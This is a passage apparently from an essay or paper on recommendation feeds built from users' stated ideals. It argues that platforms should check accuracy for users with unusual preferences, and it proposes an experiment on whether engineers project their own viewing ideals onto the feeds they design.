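The overall figures are close, but the first feed is wrong for everyone who wants comedy. Platforms should therefore check predictions separately for people whose ideals are unusual, especially those whose ideals the designer dislikes. The news article experiment would have been a weak test of this, because people's ideals for those articles were so similar. In practice, a model would probably also be less accurate for the smaller group, since it would have fewer answers to learn from.

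The most direct test would study the designers, as Ambuehl and colleagues studied their choice architects. A platform could ask engineers what they would ideally watch, wait a few days, then give them all the same set of users' answers. Each engineer would independently choose the survey question, weights and filters. If engineers who want less comedy for themselves consistently build feeds with less comedy for others, they are projecting their ideals. About 30 engineers would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, so a large platform could run the test with its own staff.
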